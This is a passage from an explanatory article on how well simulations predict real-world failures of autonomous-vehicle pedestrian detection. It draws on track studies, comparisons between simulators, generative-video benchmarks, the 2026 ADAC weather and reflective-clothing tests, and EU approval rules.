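Comparing pairs of images tests only the detector. Testers have to stage a dangerous simulated encounter to find out whether it is also dangerous for a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They built a digital copy of the site from laser scans and photographs and simulated a car running Baidu's Apollo software. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated in the road and walked on.

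The program varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A test counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so that leaves about 40 centimetres in front. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe, or about 26. The researchers chose seven tests and ran them 23 times on the track with a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform:

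| Result in simulation | Tests chosen | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated and real outcomes agreed in 19 of the 23 runs. In one of the five confirmed failures, the car braked, crept forward while the dummy hesitated, and hit it. The simulation led the researchers to this collision, which a few hand-picked tests might well have missed because unsafe tests were rare and followed no simple pattern.

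Five out of eight is 63%, but with so few runs the 95% interval is about 24% to 91%, and runs of the same test aren't fully independent. A pass in simulation is also weaker evidence of safety than 14 safe runs out of 15 suggests. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,268 tests that passed in simulation were unsafe on the track, there would be about 85 such tests, compared with about 16 from the 26 that failed. Most of the unsafe tests would then be ones that had passed in simulation. The true number is probably lower than 85, because the researchers chose borderline tests, but five clearly safe runs are too few to show how much lower.

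Results on the track also varied when the settings stayed the same. In five runs of one test, the shortest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. In the one borderline test that turned out unsafe, the car came within 1.9 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.9 metres in simulation. The researchers also fed the timings from four recorded runs back into the simulator and compared the car's simulated and real paths. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst moment, and from one another by 1 to 4. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was good enough to find useful tests but not to guarantee how the real car would behave.

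The study contains little evidence about pedestrian detectors that use camera images. The car found obstacles with a laser scanner, and the researchers attribute only one of the six unsafe runs to perception. In that run, the one with the collision, the software lost the dummy for at least a second. They attribute four of the others to planning, because the car switched between yielding and going ahead, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk.

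Track tests are too slow to check every simulated result. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half-day. At that rate, driving each of the 1,294 tests once would take 52 half-days.

A cheaper first check is to run the tests in a second simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. An automatic search found dangerous scenarios in both, but when the same scenarios were run in each, there were notable differences in which safety requirements the system violated and in how the cars and pedestrians moved. The researchers recommend using more than one simulator. A failure in only one may come from that simulator, and even a failure in both may not occur on the road if they share a weakness, such as poor models of wet asphalt.

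### Reconstructed drives and generated video

Test scenes can now come from neural reconstruction as well as from artists and game engines. A program learns a 3D model of a street from recordings of a real drive, and can then show the street from other camera positions or with the road users moved. This makes the paired comparison easy, because the program can render each recorded view again and the tester can run the detector on both the original and the copy. But testers mostly want views that nobody recorded, such as one with a child moved from the pavement into the lane. These views have no photograph to compare with, and the program has to fill in whatever the camera never saw, so good agreement on the recorded views doesn't show that the altered ones are as faithful.

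Generative video models can work from a written description or a single starting image, without a recording of the street. Appelle and Lynch (2025), in *PEDRA*, measured how realistically five of these models, including Wan2.1 and HunyuanVideo, show groups of pedestrians. They generated 900 clips per model from written descriptions, each about five seconds long, then followed the people with a tracking program and converted their paths into metres.

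Many clips looked convincing, and people mostly kept to the pavements. But some pedestrians merged with others, walked through them or vanished mid-path. Between 29% and 34% of the tracks ended in the central part of the picture, where nobody should leave the scene. This overstates how often people vanish, because a track also ends if the program loses someone or another person hides them. The comparison includes no matching figure for real video. Between 3% and 10% of the detected people were within 10 centimetres of someone else, compared with about 1% in real recordings. The average walking speed was 0.4 to 0.8 metres per second, compared with 0.9 in real recordings.

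Labels can be wrong when a pedestrian vanishes partway through a clip. If the labels follow the person's intended path, and the person disappears two seconds into a five-second clip with ten images a second, the last 30 images will have a label but no person. A detector that correctly reports nobody there would be scored as missing the person 30 times. The tester could instead create the labels with a second detector or a tracker, as Appelle and Lynch did to extract the paths, but anyone that program overlooked would then have no label.

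The faults were worst for background figures that cover few pixels. The training data may contribute, because Wan's developers removed crowded street scenes to get clearer motion. The study doesn't show how such models would perform from a moving car, because all its clips were supposed to have a fixed camera. Wrong walking speeds hardly matter for tests of single images, but they would distort any test that depends on time to collision.

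Generated still images have a related problem. Cheng and colleagues described KITTI photographs in words and had DALL-E 3 draw new images from the descriptions, but they couldn't precisely control the number or position of the vehicles. Because the objects didn't match one to one, the researchers could only compare the share of nearby objects that a detector missed in the photographs and in the generated images, which is again an average.

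### The ADAC tests of 2026

Tests of complete cars show the kind of failure that simulations have to predict. In spring 2026, ADAC, the German motoring club, tested six cars in a weather hall that can produce heavy rain, fog and the glare of a low sun. According to Auto-Medienportal's *ADAC testet Assistenzsysteme im Regen und Nebel*, the cars drove at 30 km/h towards a standing and a moving obstacle, and none passed every test. Vezess' *"Megvakul" a legtöbb modern autó, ha ez történik* (2026) adds that the moving obstacle was a dummy walking at 5 km/h.

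The Mercedes CLA did best and stopped even in dense fog. The Nio EL6, which has radar and a laser scanner as well as a camera, reacted too little or not at all when visibility was below 20 metres. With visibility just under 20 metres, a car doing 30 km/h could still have stopped, since it needs about 13 metres on a wet road under the assumptions used earlier. The BYD Seal hardly reacted in heavy rain or dense fog and didn't warn the driver that its systems were impaired.

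The Tesla Model Y, which uses only cameras, coped well with rain and light fog. In harder conditions it recognised the obstacle or gave a warning but didn't make an emergency stop. A simulation of its detector could have predicted the detection correctly without revealing that the car would fail to brake. In one run, the Mercedes also recognised a crossing pedestrian and began to brake, then stopped braking for no apparent reason. Origo reports that it hit the dummy, whereas Vezess describes the car's fault as braking for an obstacle that wasn't there.

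These tests were also partly simulated, with machine-made fog, a spotlight for the sun and a dummy for the pedestrian. They used the car's real sensors and brakes, which rules out many of the errors a renderer can introduce, but a car might still behave differently in natural fog or with a living person.

In a second study, published in October 2026, ADAC changed only the clothing. For each of six cars, it found the highest speed at which the car could avoid an adult or child dummy without high-visibility clothing in the dark. It then repeated the test at that speed with different clothes. All the cars avoided the adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest. Nearly all failed to recognise it in the standard reflective workwear of road crews and rescue services, or recognised it much too late to stop. Every car recognised the child dummy in dark clothes, but almost all failed when it wore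 reflective clothes and carried a school bag. Only the Mercedes CLA recognised the dummy dressed this way when it ran out from behind a parked car.

The result agrees with the American tests of reflective strips and workwear described at the start, although most of the cars were different. ADAC set the speed separately for each car, so the cars can't be ranked, but each car's results can be compared with each other. ADAC suspects that the software misclassifies the figures, since the sensors evidently work, and expects that updates could often fix this. Its tests of complete cars can't confirm the cause. ADAC also advises people to keep wearing reflective clothing, because the benefit of being seen by drivers far outweighs the risk from a brake that doesn't react.

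A simulator could easily fail to predict that reflective strips would cause a detection failure. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so in the headlights it looks far brighter to the car's camera than white cloth does. A renderer that treats the strips as pale fabric would show a well-lit pedestrian whom the detector finds easily. The simulation would then miss the failure, even if its images looked realistic and the average score matched that of real night images. ADAC didn't simulate its tests, so they don't measure how good any simulator is. But a manufacturer could check its own simulator with the same comparison, by rendering a child in dark clothes and in reflective ones and seeing whether the detector fails only with the reflective clothes, as the car did.

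### What regulators and safety ratings ask for

Official tests cover few of these conditions. ADAC notes that neither the law nor recognised test protocols, such as those of the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP, require cars to recognise people in reflective clothing. Vezess, citing ADAC, reports that Euro NCAP relies on manufacturers' data for poor visibility. If some of those data come from simulation, the rating depends on how well the manufacturer has validated its simulator.

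For automated vehicles, the European Union set conditions in 2022 with Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. A manufacturer that wants to use virtual tests as evidence for approval has to show that its simulation is credible. The assessment covers five properties:

- capability: what the simulation can model and what risks its use involves
- accuracy: how well it reproduces measured data
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
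- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the automated system and its operational design domain

None of these headings specifies how closely simulated misses have to match real ones. The TNO results show that equal average scores are inadequate evidence of accuracy, though a manufacturer could try to rely on them. To make a convincing case for a pedestrian detector, the manufacturer would need paired simulated and real results for each important condition, with missed and false warnings counted separately, on scenes not used to calibrate the simulator. It would also have to repeat at least part of this comparison each time it retrained the detector.
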